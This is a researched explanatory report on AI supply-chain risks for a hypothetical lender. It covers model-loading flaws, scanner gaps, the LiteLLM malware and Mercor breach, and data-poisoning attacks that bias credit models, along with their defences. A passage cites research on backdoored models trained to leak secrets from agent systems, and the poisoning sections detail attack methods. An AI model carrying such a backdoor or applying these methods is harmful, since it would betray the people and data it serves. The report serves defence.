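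Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had three flaws that let a model repository run code despite the trust option. Researchers at Zafran Labs found that the library loaded a model in two stages but checked trust only in the first, so code that entered at the second stage was not checked (The Hacker News, *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code*, 2026). Version 0.38.0 fixed this in early May, before the researchers published their findings.

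Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, and Keras had similar vulnerabilities. Both describe a model in structured text instead of pickle, which their developers advertise as a protection. Digregorio and colleagues read both libraries' source code and found six new ways to make a model file run code. The text in the file names the Python objects that the loader should build, so safety depends on how strictly the loader checks those names. The Skops loader sometimes checked one part of the description and acted on another. Keras silently ignored its safe mode when loading a file in an older format.

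The maintainers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, and wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Fixes also take time to reach users. After Keras released its first important patch, users still downloaded versions from 2023 much more often than most newer ones.

### How well the scanners work

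Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with ClamAV, a general malware scanner, and PickleScan, which lists the functions that a pickle file would call. It also displays scan results from two outside services, Protect AI and JFrog. Neither Siddiq and colleagues nor Digregorio and colleagues found documented malware scanning on any other hub they studied, though maintainers at OpenMMLab review each contribution by hand.

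In 2024 Casey and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of the files in formats the researchers considered unsafe. Much of the shortfall came from formats that its scanner did not cover. Their figures imply that it flagged about 60% of pickle-based files. The study measured whether Hugging Face warned about a risky format, not whether it could recognise an attack.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the second ability with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded seven files that would open a command shell and four harmless ones for comparison. Six of the seven used flaws that the team had found and that had been public for several weeks.

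| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven malicious files | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Four harmless files | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Because the 11 files were chosen to be difficult, these results cannot give an error rate for the whole hub, but they do show why scanners fail. Each scanner supports only certain formats, and none supported Skops, which explains the two malicious files labeled "safe". One scanner returned "no issue" for a Skops file and another returned "not a model", and the hub's summary reported these results as clean.

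Scanners also compare files with a list of known threats, so a new attack can go undetected until someone adds it. Protect AI's scanner detected one of the new Keras attacks after the company added a definition based on the published flaw, while JFrog's scanner missed the same file.

The false alarms instead came from Lambda layers, which hold arbitrary Python code in some Keras models and have many legitimate uses. Both outside scanners flagged harmless files because they contained a Lambda layer, without determining what its code did. Since Protect AI was one of these scanners, the models flagged in the study by Nguyen and colleagues may include harmless ones with Lambda layers.

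There is also a gap in scanning the Python files that accompany a model. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ClamAV and two similar tools on the repositories with custom code, and the tools flagged nothing in the code that would run during loading. But these tools mainly inspect model files, so the result is little evidence that the Python code is safe. General code checkers produced thousands of warnings, but on Hugging Face nearly four-fifths of the warnings from one checker, Bandit, were about a harmless programming habit. A search for known malware patterns mostly matched a file format for 3D graphics. The study found plenty of careless code but no confirmed malware.

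Users seem to put more trust in these protections than the tests support. Digregorio and colleagues showed two versions of a Keras loading command to 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Forty-four worried that the file might run code when safe mode was off, compared with eight when it was on, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 with safe mode on. Thirty-nine said a hub with built-in scanning would make them more comfortable. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the proportions may not hold for developers in general, but the change within the same group was large.

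### Familiar names with new owners

Programs usually request a model by account name and model name, so whoever controls the account decides which files they receive. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could take over a respected developer's account and replace a model, while its download count and the account's badge continue to reassure users. On Hugging Face, a verified badge confirms which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has audited its models.

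An attacker could get the same result without a break-in by taking over an abandoned account name. Suppose a small research group deletes its account, and the hub lets someone else register the name. The new owner could create a model with the old title, and every program that still requested it would receive the new files, even though nobody at the lender had changed anything. The danger depends on whether the hub releases old names and on how many programs still use them. Siddiq and colleagues measured neither, and their three attack scenarios do not include this one.

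Hugging Face advises users to pin a model, which means requesting it by the identifier of a specific commit. This protects against both cases because a new owner cannot put different files under that identifier, so the request fails instead of returning the wrong model. Keeping a private copy gives the same protection, and the copy remains available if the original is deleted.

### What safetensors cannot detect

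Neither pinning a model nor converting it to safetensors changes its weights. If someone had trained the lender's language model to understate the incomes on payslips from group B, converting it to safetensors would copy the same weights into the new file, and the model would still misread those payslips. A scanner that looks for executable code would find none, because the harmful behaviour would be in the weights.

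## How customer data is exposed, and what limits the exposure

The invented lender keeps its applications in a database and the uploaded payslips and bank statements in cloud storage. Copies pass through the gateway library whenever a model has to process them. A tampered component can steal the passwords that open the stored records, or read the copies as they pass through. A flaw in a component nobody has tampered with can expose the same data by accident, and a downloaded model with tampered weights can leak data it learned in training or receives in use. Stolen passwords are by far the best documented of these routes.

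### Stolen keys to databases and storage

The malware in LiteLLM's March releases searched the environment variables and configuration files where programs usually find their database passwords and cloud access keys. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* counts more than 50 kinds of secret that the malware searched for, including the settings of four common database systems and keys to AI providers and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. When the malware found Amazon credentials, it used them to request more passwords from Amazon's password store. Moving a password from a file into that store therefore gave no protection if the infected program had permission to fetch it.

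The malware encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a newly registered domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. When that failed, according to the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there, so some companies' passwords became public without their knowledge.

The attacker gets customer data in a second step, by logging in with a stolen key. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) cites a case with strong evidence for both steps. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the tampered Trivy scanner. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data.

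Months can pass between the two steps, because a copied key works until someone cancels it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that in August the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By 2 April 2026 it had confirmed a security incident and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It also said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. It did not answer Nolan's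 questions about what the hackers claimed to have.

The claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion group known for tricking employees into giving up their logins. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* puts the amount of data claimed at hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan puts it at up to four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the four terabytes down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. This data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The article presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Mercor later called the claims in the lawsuits against it "speculative", according to a Wall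 Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

Journalists have verified much less. TechCrunch reviewed a sample that referred to Slack messages and included videos, apparently of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The sample is some evidence that Lapsus$ had Mercor material, but it cannot confirm how much data was taken or whether it included Social Security numbers.

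It is also unclear how the group got the data. In August, Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, found Mercor's keys in an archive from the same campaign. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* lists keys to Anthropic's models, to a project-management tool and to two services that run or monitor data pipelines. It infers that attackers "likely" used them. The find is good evidence that the malware reached Mercor's secrets, but it does not show how anyone could have used those keys to obtain terabytes of interview videos. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, whom Nolan cites, believe that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, has begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got the data. Lapsus$ has since claimed that it sold all the data to Chinese enterprises, a claim Hudson Rock repeats without confirming.

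Besides the exposure of personal data, Mercor's customers were worried that its files might reveal how each AI company selects and labels training data. Several competitors used Mercor as a supplier. Meta paused its work with Mercor, a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April, according to The Next Web.

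### The archive of August 2026

The archive that contained Mercor's keys holds 153 GB in 433,909 files, many of which are copies of a running build server's settings and memory. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* traces 118,829 captured runs to 2,488 corporate domains. If each run is one file, nearly three-quarters of the files have no known owner. Many of the files without a known owner contain working passwords but no company name, domain or server name, so Hudson Rock does not know whom to warn. The data appears to be genuine. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that Beaumont said he had confirmed it with several victims.

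CloudSEK, which obtained its data separately, reports more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 "pipelines". The second figure is probably also a count of files, because it is very close to Hudson Rock's file count. One company, Orange, accounts for 5,642 runs in CloudSEK's list.

The compromised Trivy scanner, not LiteLLM, was probably the first source of exposed data for most of the 2,188 organisations whose records SOCRadar examined. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of them (95%) had lost data before 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The earliest capture dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. These dates are inconsistent with the account of Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, who told Help Net Security that the 40 minutes in which LiteLLM was infected had led to more than 430,000 captures. A company that searched its systems only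 for LiteLLM could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

A company's name in the archive does not prove that anyone broke into its systems. CloudSEK recommends three labels:

- *exposed*, when evidence links an organisation to a tampered component;
- *probable compromise*, when the malware ran or had access to credentials;
- *confirmed compromise*, when someone has verified theft, intrusion or later use.

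It asks readers to treat the companies on its list as "potentially exposed" until someone has verified more.

The company named may even be the wrong one. One file contained the email address of a SiriusXM employee, but the server names in it belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Other files may hold nothing a thief can use. CloudSEK's list shows 2,242 runs for Volkswagen and no secrets. Secrets may also have expired or may open only a test system, and a large number can come from very few files. SOCRadar found one entry with 3,459 secrets in six files. These lists rate many matches "high confidence", but the rating covers only whose files they are, not whether anyone used the contents.

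Some of the companies seem to have had data stolen. The ransomware group Vect, a partner of TeamPCP, claims to have taken 700 GB from Guesty, which makes software for managing rental properties. Vect says this includes Guesty's user base and four million emails. It also claims to have taken 250 GB from S&P Global. Hudson Rock found cloud keys from both companies in the archive, but it reconstructed the attack routes itself, and the amounts come from Vect. CloudSEK, Hudson Rock and SOCRadar all sell monitoring for this kind of exposure, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers.

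### Limiting what a stolen key opens

A library can read the credentials of the program that loads it. The lender cannot prevent this, but it can limit what those credentials give access to and how long they stay valid.

A narrow credential gives a program access only to what it needs. The lender's gateway needs keys to the model providers but not the database password. If the lender runs the gateway as a separate service under its own account, a tampered version can read only the provider keys. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) applies the same principle to customer-service agents, which may need to see an order's status but not payment systems or internal notes. The extra work is mostly administrative. Each program needs its own account and list of permissions, and leaving out a required permission can stop the program during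 working hours.

A short-lived credential expires automatically, for example after an hour. If the LiteLLM master key whose history The Hacker News traced had been short-lived, it would have expired long before October. But a short lifetime gives little protection while malware is still on the machine, because the malware can request a new credential whenever the program can. The March malware left a backdoor that checked for new instructions every 50 minutes, so a company that found it had to rebuild the machine before replacing the keys, or the attacker could have taken the new ones. Programs that use short-lived credentials also depend on the service that issues them, and some older databases and outside suppliers accept only fixed passwords.

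Replacing keys can fail even without a backdoor. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, began replacing stolen credentials around 1 March, but not all at once. Aqua, as quoted by Trend Micro, said the attackers may have seen the new credentials.

The lender can also try to stop the data from leaving by letting its servers contact only approved addresses and blocking everything else, including name lookups, which can also carry data. The domain that received the data stolen in March would not have been on the approved list. The fallback would still have worked at any company that lets its build servers contact GitHub, as many have to. The list also has to be kept up to date, because connections to a new supplier or a changed address fail until someone adds it.

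Separating the build and production environments addresses the weakness that the August archive exposed. A build server that tests the software on invented credit applications needs no password to the real ones, so a tampered scanner running there will not find one. However, the lender has to pay for two environments, and its tests will miss some faults that appear only with real payslips. The separation is also never complete, because the build server has to deliver new software to production. An attacker who gains that access can send malicious code to the program that reads the real records.

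### A gateway that reads the traffic

A tampered gateway can copy customer data without a database password, because the data passes through it. Encrypted connections do not prevent this, since they protect text only while it travels between two computers, and the gateway handles the text before encryption and after decryption.

The malicious version captures only the data that passes through it while it is running, whereas a storage key may give an attacker access to years of records. But the malicious version also captures text that the lender may never store, such as a customer's messages to a chat assistant.

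The LiteLLM malware does not seem to have collected prompts. Trend Micro's description of the March version lists keys, configuration files and cryptocurrency wallets as what it collected. However, the backdoor could download and run any other program, so the attackers could have copied prompts from some victims later, and an analysis of the original malware would not show it. CloudSEK warns that stolen provider keys and gateway credentials may expose prompts and other data even after a company has removed the malicious library.

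The most direct protection is to remove identifying data before sending a request. The lender can run its own small program that replaces "Maria Keller, account 4471" with "PERSON_1, ACCOUNT_1", keeps the table of codes, and puts the real details back into the reply. This program has to run separately from the gateway, which could otherwise read the table in memory. The hosted service that drafts the lender's letters can also use placeholders, which the lender fills in on its own server.

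This protection reduces accuracy. Software that removes names will miss some, and a job title combined with a small employer can identify a person without any name. If the lender removes the employer too, it can no longer use the language model to find how long the applicant has worked there. The removal program also processes every document in full. If the lender builds it around a downloaded name-recognition model, it has added another third-party component with access to the raw data.

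Short log retention limits how far back an intruder can read. If a gateway stores the text of every prompt for a year, an attacker who compromises it can read a year of prompts, including those about customers who applied long before the attack. Deleting the text after a week exposes less data, but it also leaves the lender with less evidence when a customer complains or an investigator wants to know whose data was in a request. The lender can preserve some evidence by keeping the time, size and destination of each request longer than its text.

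Blocking outbound connections works better for a gateway than for most programs, because a gateway needs to contact only a few model providers. Blocking would not stop an attacker who found a way to pass data through one of those providers.

### Flaws in an honest gateway

An attacker can exploit an existing flaw in the gateway without tampering with it. LiteLLM's gateway checks the key in each request's Authorization header, a line of text that the sender writes. In an SQL injection, an attacker writes text that a database treats partly as a command. LiteLLM disclosed that in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, a specially written header could, under certain conditions, reach a vulnerable database query. The sender needed no valid key because the flaw was in the code that checked for one.

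Someone reported the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding vulnerabilities. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7 before announcing it. The data an attacker could obtain depended on whether outsiders could reach the gateway, on the permissions of its database account and on what the company had stored there. At the lender, the stored data might include access keys and logged prompts.

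The affected range includes version 1.82.6, the last one before the malicious releases of March. A lender that froze its gateway at 1.82.6 to avoid the malware therefore kept the SQL flaw, while one that always installed the newest version got the fix but risked installing the malware first. A lender needs to pin the version and have someone read the security notices and decide when to upgrade. That takes staff time, and the upgrade may be urgent. LiteLLM announced after the October attack that it would first distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded. Companies without access to that registry will get those fixes later.

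A logging fault that LiteLLM reported on 18 March 2026 exposed secrets without an attack. Companies can add their own filters, called guardrails, to the gateway to check requests and replies. If a guardrail returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM wrote that result to its logs, sometimes with the Authorization header and its keys in plain text. The keys could then appear in the spending logs, which some administrators can read, and in traces, which are records of a program's activity. Companies often send traces to a separate monitoring system, where anyone with access could read the keys. LiteLLM gives the duration of the fault as "unknown", so the safest course for a company with such a guardrail was to replace every key that had passed through it.

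LiteLLM has since fixed several other flaws, some of which auditors and independent researchers found after the March attack. One let outsiders bypass the login, but only if a company had turned on an optional login method. Another, fixed in version 1.84.0, could give people without a key access to protected management functions under three specific conditions.

The lender can avoid much of this risk by making the gateway reachable only from its own network. Outside partners and staff who work elsewhere then need a secure connection into that network, which somebody has to run. A database account with few permissions limits what an injected command can do. A filter that deletes keys before anything reaches the logs would have contained the March fault.

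Keeping logs for a shorter time leaves fewer exposed keys in them, but it can also remove evidence of an attack. LiteLLM advised users whose gateway had been open to untrusted networks to search their database's query history for signs of the SQL attack. A lender that deletes this history after a week cannot find out whether someone attacked it a month earlier. Query history usually contains less personal data than prompts do, so it is the better of the two to keep.

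### Leakage through a model's weights

A model's weights retain traces of the data used to train them. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit these traces by corrupting a pretrained model to steal the data a later user fine-tunes it on.

If the lender fine-tunes a corrupted model on 50,000 old applications, the attacker still needs a copy of the fine-tuned weights or a way to query the model. The danger is therefore greatest if the lender publishes the model, shares it with a partner or lets customers query it directly.

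Later research looks beyond training data to leaks of any data a model can access in use. Haryati and Zychlinski showed in a laboratory that someone can train a downloadable model to leak secrets from the system where it works as an agent (a model with tools for carrying out actions). They cite several related experiments from the same year. These are research demonstrations, whereas the thefts of credentials have real victims.

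The lender should not turn its document reader into an agent, because the reader only has to return a short record with fixed fields. The lender's code can reject any reply that contains anything else. Without tools, a tampered model cannot open files or contact an outsider on its own. It also cannot look up a missing document, which is less convenient for the lender. Before fine-tuning, the lender can remove names and account numbers from the old applications, though this takes more preparation and may make the model less accurate.

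### What the lender would still lose

Suppose a malicious gateway runs at the lender for two days before anyone notices. The lender receives 1,000 applications a day and has stored three years of them, about 1.1 million. In the first case below, the gateway runs in the same environment that holds the database password. In the second, the lender has applied the controls, but the attacker has found a way past the outbound block.

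| What the attacker can reach | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stored applications | About 1.1 million | None, because the gateway has no database password |
| Prompts in the gateway's logs | 90 days: 90,000 applications | 7 days: 7,000 applications, names replaced |
| Requests during the two days | 2,000 applications | 2,000 applications, names replaced |
| Keys to model providers | Usable until someone cancels them | Usable for up to an hour after the gateway stops |

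The controls reduce the number of people affected from about 1.1 million to 9,000. The attacker still has the incomes, rents and debts of those 9,000, and can probably work out who some of them are. If the removal program misses a name in one in 50 applications, 180 of the 9,000 appear under their own names.

The result would be worse if the malicious library were in the scoring program, which has to read applications to score them. The lender can restrict that program to the current day's applications, which would limit the exposure to 1,000 people a day. The job that retrains the scoring model also needs past loans, so a malicious library there could read the whole loan history. The lender would have to rely on removing names beforehand and giving the job no outside connection.

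## How poisoned data or altered code turns credit scores against a group

The lender retrains its scoring model on past loans, some of which it bought. Someone who adds false loans to that data, or changes real ones, can make the next model refuse more people from group B. Researchers have tried this attack, called *data poisoning*, on public credit datasets. An attacker whose code runs inside the scoring service could get a similar result without changing the data or the model.

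### Two early attacks

Most early work on poisoning focused on making models less accurate. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) designed two attacks to make models unfair instead. They suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a model, such as one that a government agency uses, or profit from biased loan decisions. Both attacks add records to the training data without changing the existing ones.

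The *anchoring attack* adds false records that resemble real ones but have the opposite outcome. Suppose a borrower from group B earned 3,100 a month, paid 900 in rent and repaid the loan. The attacker adds three records with the same details and the same group, but marks them as defaults. Three of the four records with those details are now defaults, so the model is likely to refuse similar applicants from B. The attacker also copies the records of borrowers from group A who defaulted, but marks the copies as repaid. The attacker can pick the borrowers to copy at random, or pick those who resemble the largest number of other borrowers so that each false record affects more people.

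The *influence attack* starts from a measure of how strongly the model favours one group, and adjusts the false records to increase it. The measure is the covariance between group membership and the decision:

**Cov(z, d)** ≈ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

N is the number of applicants. For applicant i, zᵢ is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and z̄ is the average of these values. The last term, dᵢ, is the applicant's distance from the model's decision boundary, positive for approval and negative for refusal. Here are six invented applicants before and after an attack.

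| Applicant | Group | z − z̄ | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| 2 | A | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | A | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | B | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | B | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | B | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Before the attack, the distances in each group add up to 2, so the covariance is (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 6 = 0. After the attack, applicant 5 no longer gets the loan, and the distances add up to 3.5 in A and −2.5 in B, so the covariance is (0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2.5) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

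The covariance changes with every small shift in the scores, whereas approval rates change only when someone's score crosses the boundary. The attacker can therefore use the covariance to find which small change to a false record does more damage. The attack starts with many copies of one positive record from A and one negative record from B. It then trains a model, moves the copies in the direction that most increases a mixture of prediction error and covariance, and repeats. After each move, it brings the copies back within the range that an anomaly detector would accept, so a search for odd-looking records may not find them.

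Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 credit profiles, and on data about reoffending and drug use. They defined the groups by gender. The influence attack increased unfairness the most, while an older attack designed to reduce accuracy had little effect on fairness. The anchoring attack was weaker but much faster to compute, and it does not require the attacker to know how the victim trains the model.

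### False records chosen by a stand-in model

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) studies an attack meant to make a model decide by group alone, approving everyone in group A and refusing everyone in group B. It proves that an attacker who can add unlimited false records can always do this to naive Bayes, a simple model that multiplies together a separate probability for each feature. As the false records accumulate, group membership predicts the outcome more and more strongly, while the other features stop predicting anything.

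An attacker with a limited supply of records has to choose them carefully. Chan and Tong choose them using a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's.

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the real data and any false records added so far.
2. A formula estimates whether the next batch would widen the gap more if it went into group A or group B.
3. The attacker finds real people in that group whom the surrogate does not yet treat as the attacker wants, meaning people in A whom it refuses or people in B whom it approves.
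4. The attacker copies their details, marks the copies from A as good borrowers or the copies from B as bad ones, and adds them to the data.
5. The process repeats until the attacker has added the planned number.

The researchers produced 100 candidate sets of false records for each test and kept the one with the best balance between unfairness and accuracy. They used the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues. The models were naive Bayes, logistic regression (which adds up weighted features, like a traditional scorecard), decision trees, and k-nearest neighbours (which copies the outcome of the most similar past cases).

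The table gives the results on German credit data, as changes in percentage points, when the attacker adds as many false records as there are real ones. The comparison is with the version of the random anchoring attack that selects for unfairness.

| Model | Parity gap, new attack | Parity gap, anchoring | Accuracy, new attack | Accuracy, anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +27.3 | +4.6 | −41.0 | −6.5 |
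| Logistic regression | +78.2 | +37.2 | −23.5 | −6.5 |
| Decision tree | +63.7 | −4.1 | −21.5 | −10.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | +15.2 | −8.3 | −18.5 | −1.5 |

The new attack widened the gap for every type of model, whereas anchoring slightly narrowed it for two of them. But half of the training data in this table is false, far more than the "small fraction" described in the paper's abstract. The accuracy of a logistic regression model would also fall from 90% to 66.5%, and any lender that measured accuracy on clean data would reject it. About 70% of the German records have the same outcome, so a model that predicted that outcome for everyone would be more accurate.

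Chan and Tong also tested smaller numbers of false records, and their attack still did more damage than anchoring in most cases. With few false records, choosing people by the surrogate's predictions worked about as well as choosing them by their recorded outcomes. A real attacker would probably be limited to few false records, so the surrogate would help least in practice. The tested models also used gender as an input. A scoring model without that input could use gender only indirectly, through related fields, which should weaken the attack, though Chan and Tong did not measure by how much.

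### Lenders that train a model together

Other recent experiments involve federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their customers' records. Each organisation trains the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. A malicious organisation can send biased weights without tampering with anyone's data.

In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the malicious member minimises its prediction error minus λ times a measure of unfairness. A larger λ makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. On census income data, the model was already very unfair before the attack, with a parity gap of 37.1 points. One malicious member increased the gap to 44.3 points, and two increased it to 49.8. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so a check on accuracy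 alone would have missed the attack.

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, tried a similar attack on the German data and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. With three members training together on the Taiwanese data, a moderate attack lowered the malicious member's accuracy by only about half a percentage point, and its own model had an equal opportunity gap of 55 points. In the strongest attack, the honest members also had gaps of 41 to 54 points, however the server combined the weights. The researchers attributed these gaps to imbalance in the data. The experiment shows that a biased member can avoid notice, but it is much weaker evidence of how far one would harm the other lenders' customers.

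### What a data supplier could do to the lender

The invented lender trains its model alone, so its exposure comes through the records it buys. Suppose it uses 100,000 past loans, 20,000 of them from the supplier. Even if an attacker replaced every purchased record with a false one, there would be one false record for every four real ones, a quarter of the ratio in Chan and Tong's table. A ratio of one to ten, at the low end of what Mehrabi and colleagues tried, would require about 9,100 false records, nearly half of the purchase.

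The attacker would also know less than in the experiments. Chan and Tong's attacker has the whole training set, while someone at the supplier has only the part it sells and must guess which fields and what type of model the lender uses. Chan and Tong leave to future work what happens when the attacker's surrogate model differs from the real one. A lender that buys data therefore gives an attacker an opening, but under worse conditions than the published results assume.

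Anyone who controls the labels (here, whether each borrower repaid) can change them, which is simpler than inventing borrowers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, warns that attackers "might invert default labels" so that a model refuses legitimate borrowers, but it describes no case of this happening.

Suppose 4,000 of the bought loans went to people in group B, and 2,800 of those people repaid. Changing 700 repayments to defaults would raise the group's default rate in the bought data from 30% to 47.5%. Those 700 loans are less than 1% of the training data. If group B also makes up a fifth of the lender's own records, with the same 30% default rate, the group's rate in the combined data rises only to 33.5%. The change would probably affect the model, but only to a limited extent.

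### Which tests would reveal the bias

These attacks change how the model treats ordinary applicants, so the lender can detect them by measuring approval rates on clean test data. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger is harder to find. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect tampering that affects a small group. In the earlier example, where tampering cut group B's approvals for the day from 120 to 90, the share of correct decisions across all 1,000 applicants would drop by only 2.6 percentage points. A lender could easily attribute that to a change in the economy.

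The test data has to be clean as well. Lenders commonly set aside part of their data for testing, and if they do this after the poisoning, the test set contains false outcomes too. On the tampered day, the lender refused 56 of the 140 good borrowers in B. Suppose the test data wrongly lists 40 of those 56 as defaulters. The lender would calculate that it had approved 84 of 100 good borrowers in B, or 84%, compared with 80% in A, and conclude that the model slightly favours B. The approval rates would still be 45% and 60%, because they do not depend on who repaid. A lender that suspects its labels should therefore trust the demographic parity difference and the adverse impact ratio more than the equal opportunity difference.

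A lender can also compare the bought records with its own before training. A default rate for group B of 47.5% in the bought records and 30% in its own would stand out. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as larger loans among the supplier's borrowers, but it would justify calling the supplier to ask.

All these checks require the lender to know or estimate who belongs to which group, and to choose the right group to measure. Chan and Tong point out that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group it targets.

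### Defences that researchers have tested

The best-tested defence for bought data is *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021), which needs data from several sources. For each pair of sources, it adds up how much a model's accuracy could differ between them, how much its parity gap could differ, and how much the share of each group differs. The total is the distance between the two sources. Before training, FLEA keeps the sources that are close to a majority of the others and discards the rest. This works if most sources are clean, because a harmful one can then be close only to a minority.

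The researchers divided the German credit data into five sources and corrupted two of them, using manipulations that included the random anchoring attack. They reported the worst result across the manipulations. Fairness-aware training without a filter left a parity gap of 21.3 points. With FLEA, the gap was 6.6 points, close to the 5.6 points of a hypothetical learner that knew which sources were clean. Accuracy also rose, from 58.0% to 65.9%.

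FLEA fails if half or more of the sources are bad, and Iofinova and colleagues cite a proof that no method can give full protection when all the data comes as one set. The hypothetical lender has only two sources, its own loans and the supplier's, so if they disagree, FLEA cannot identify which one is wrong. The lender can treat its own records as the reference, since it knows where they came from, or it can buy from more suppliers. More suppliers help only if they collect their data independently, because three companies that resell the same credit bureau's files count as one source.

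For lenders that train together, Trivedi and colleagues propose giving less weight to members with biased models. Each member k reports its equal opportunity gap Fₖ, as a number from 0 to 1, and the server sets its share of the combined model:

**Share of member k** = (η − Fₖ) ÷ Σ (η − Fⱼ)

The sum covers all members, and η is a setting slightly above 1. If η is 1.01 and three members have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, subtracting each gap from η gives 0.16, 0.79 and 0.79, which total 1.74. Dividing by that total gives the biased member, whose gap is 0.85, a 9% share instead of the 33% it would have if shares were equal.

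In the moderate attack on the Taiwanese data, this reduced the attacker's share from 33% to 20%. On census data, the attacker received slightly more than an equal share at three of the four attack strengths, because the honest members were so unfair themselves. The method also relies on members to report their gaps honestly, which an attacker may not do. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this, and call an earlier method, FairTrade, the strongest published defence against this kind of attack. In tests by Kasyap and colleagues, FairTrade held the parity gap to 4.9 points with one malicious member, but nobody has yet compared the two methods directly.

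Another approach is to remove information about the group before training, so that false labels cannot teach the model to use it. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) did this with numerical summaries of lung scans in *Towards Fair Medical AI*. When they flipped the cancer labels of male patients, the equal opportunity gap approached its maximum of 1 with the original summaries, but never exceeded 0.046 with the altered ones. A simple classifier could still guess a patient's sex correctly from the altered summaries 65% of the time, down from 99% with the originals. The study did not test credit data, where the same step could also remove useful information, because fields that reveal a person's group, such as address or occupation, may also help predict repayment.

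### Altered code in the scoring service

The following is inferred from the access that a library has, not from known attacks. An attacker who controls a library in the scoring program can interfere with the program directly and needs no training data. The table lists four possible changes, assuming that the lender's cut-off is a score of 600.

| What the library changes | Example | Where it could show |
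|---|---|---|
| An input value | Incomes fall by 5% for addresses where mostly group B lives | The scored income differs from the one on the application |
| The default for a missing value | An empty field counts as 0 instead of 36 | The field's average drops in the stored inputs |
| The score threshold | The cut-off rises to 620 for the same addresses | The lender refuses people with scores above 600 |
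| The model version | The program calls an old model that the lender retired as unfair | The old version's number appears in the log |

If the same program writes the log, the library could falsify that too, so the lender would need a separate record, such as the original application form.

This kind of attack requires knowledge of the lender. The criminals who tampered with LiteLLM reached thousands of companies at once and could not have known the field names in each one's scoring program. The same code can steal passwords at any company, but code that lowers one group's scores has to fit the lender's program. The attacker would probably need a second step, such as using a backdoor like the one in the March malware to study the lender's code and then send a program written for it. The attacker would also need a reason to do this extra work when the stolen passwords are already worth money.

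### A changed default at the lender

Changing the default for missing values can mean editing a single number in the code. According to *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), credit-scoring results can be highly sensitive to errors in the input data and to how developers prepare each field.

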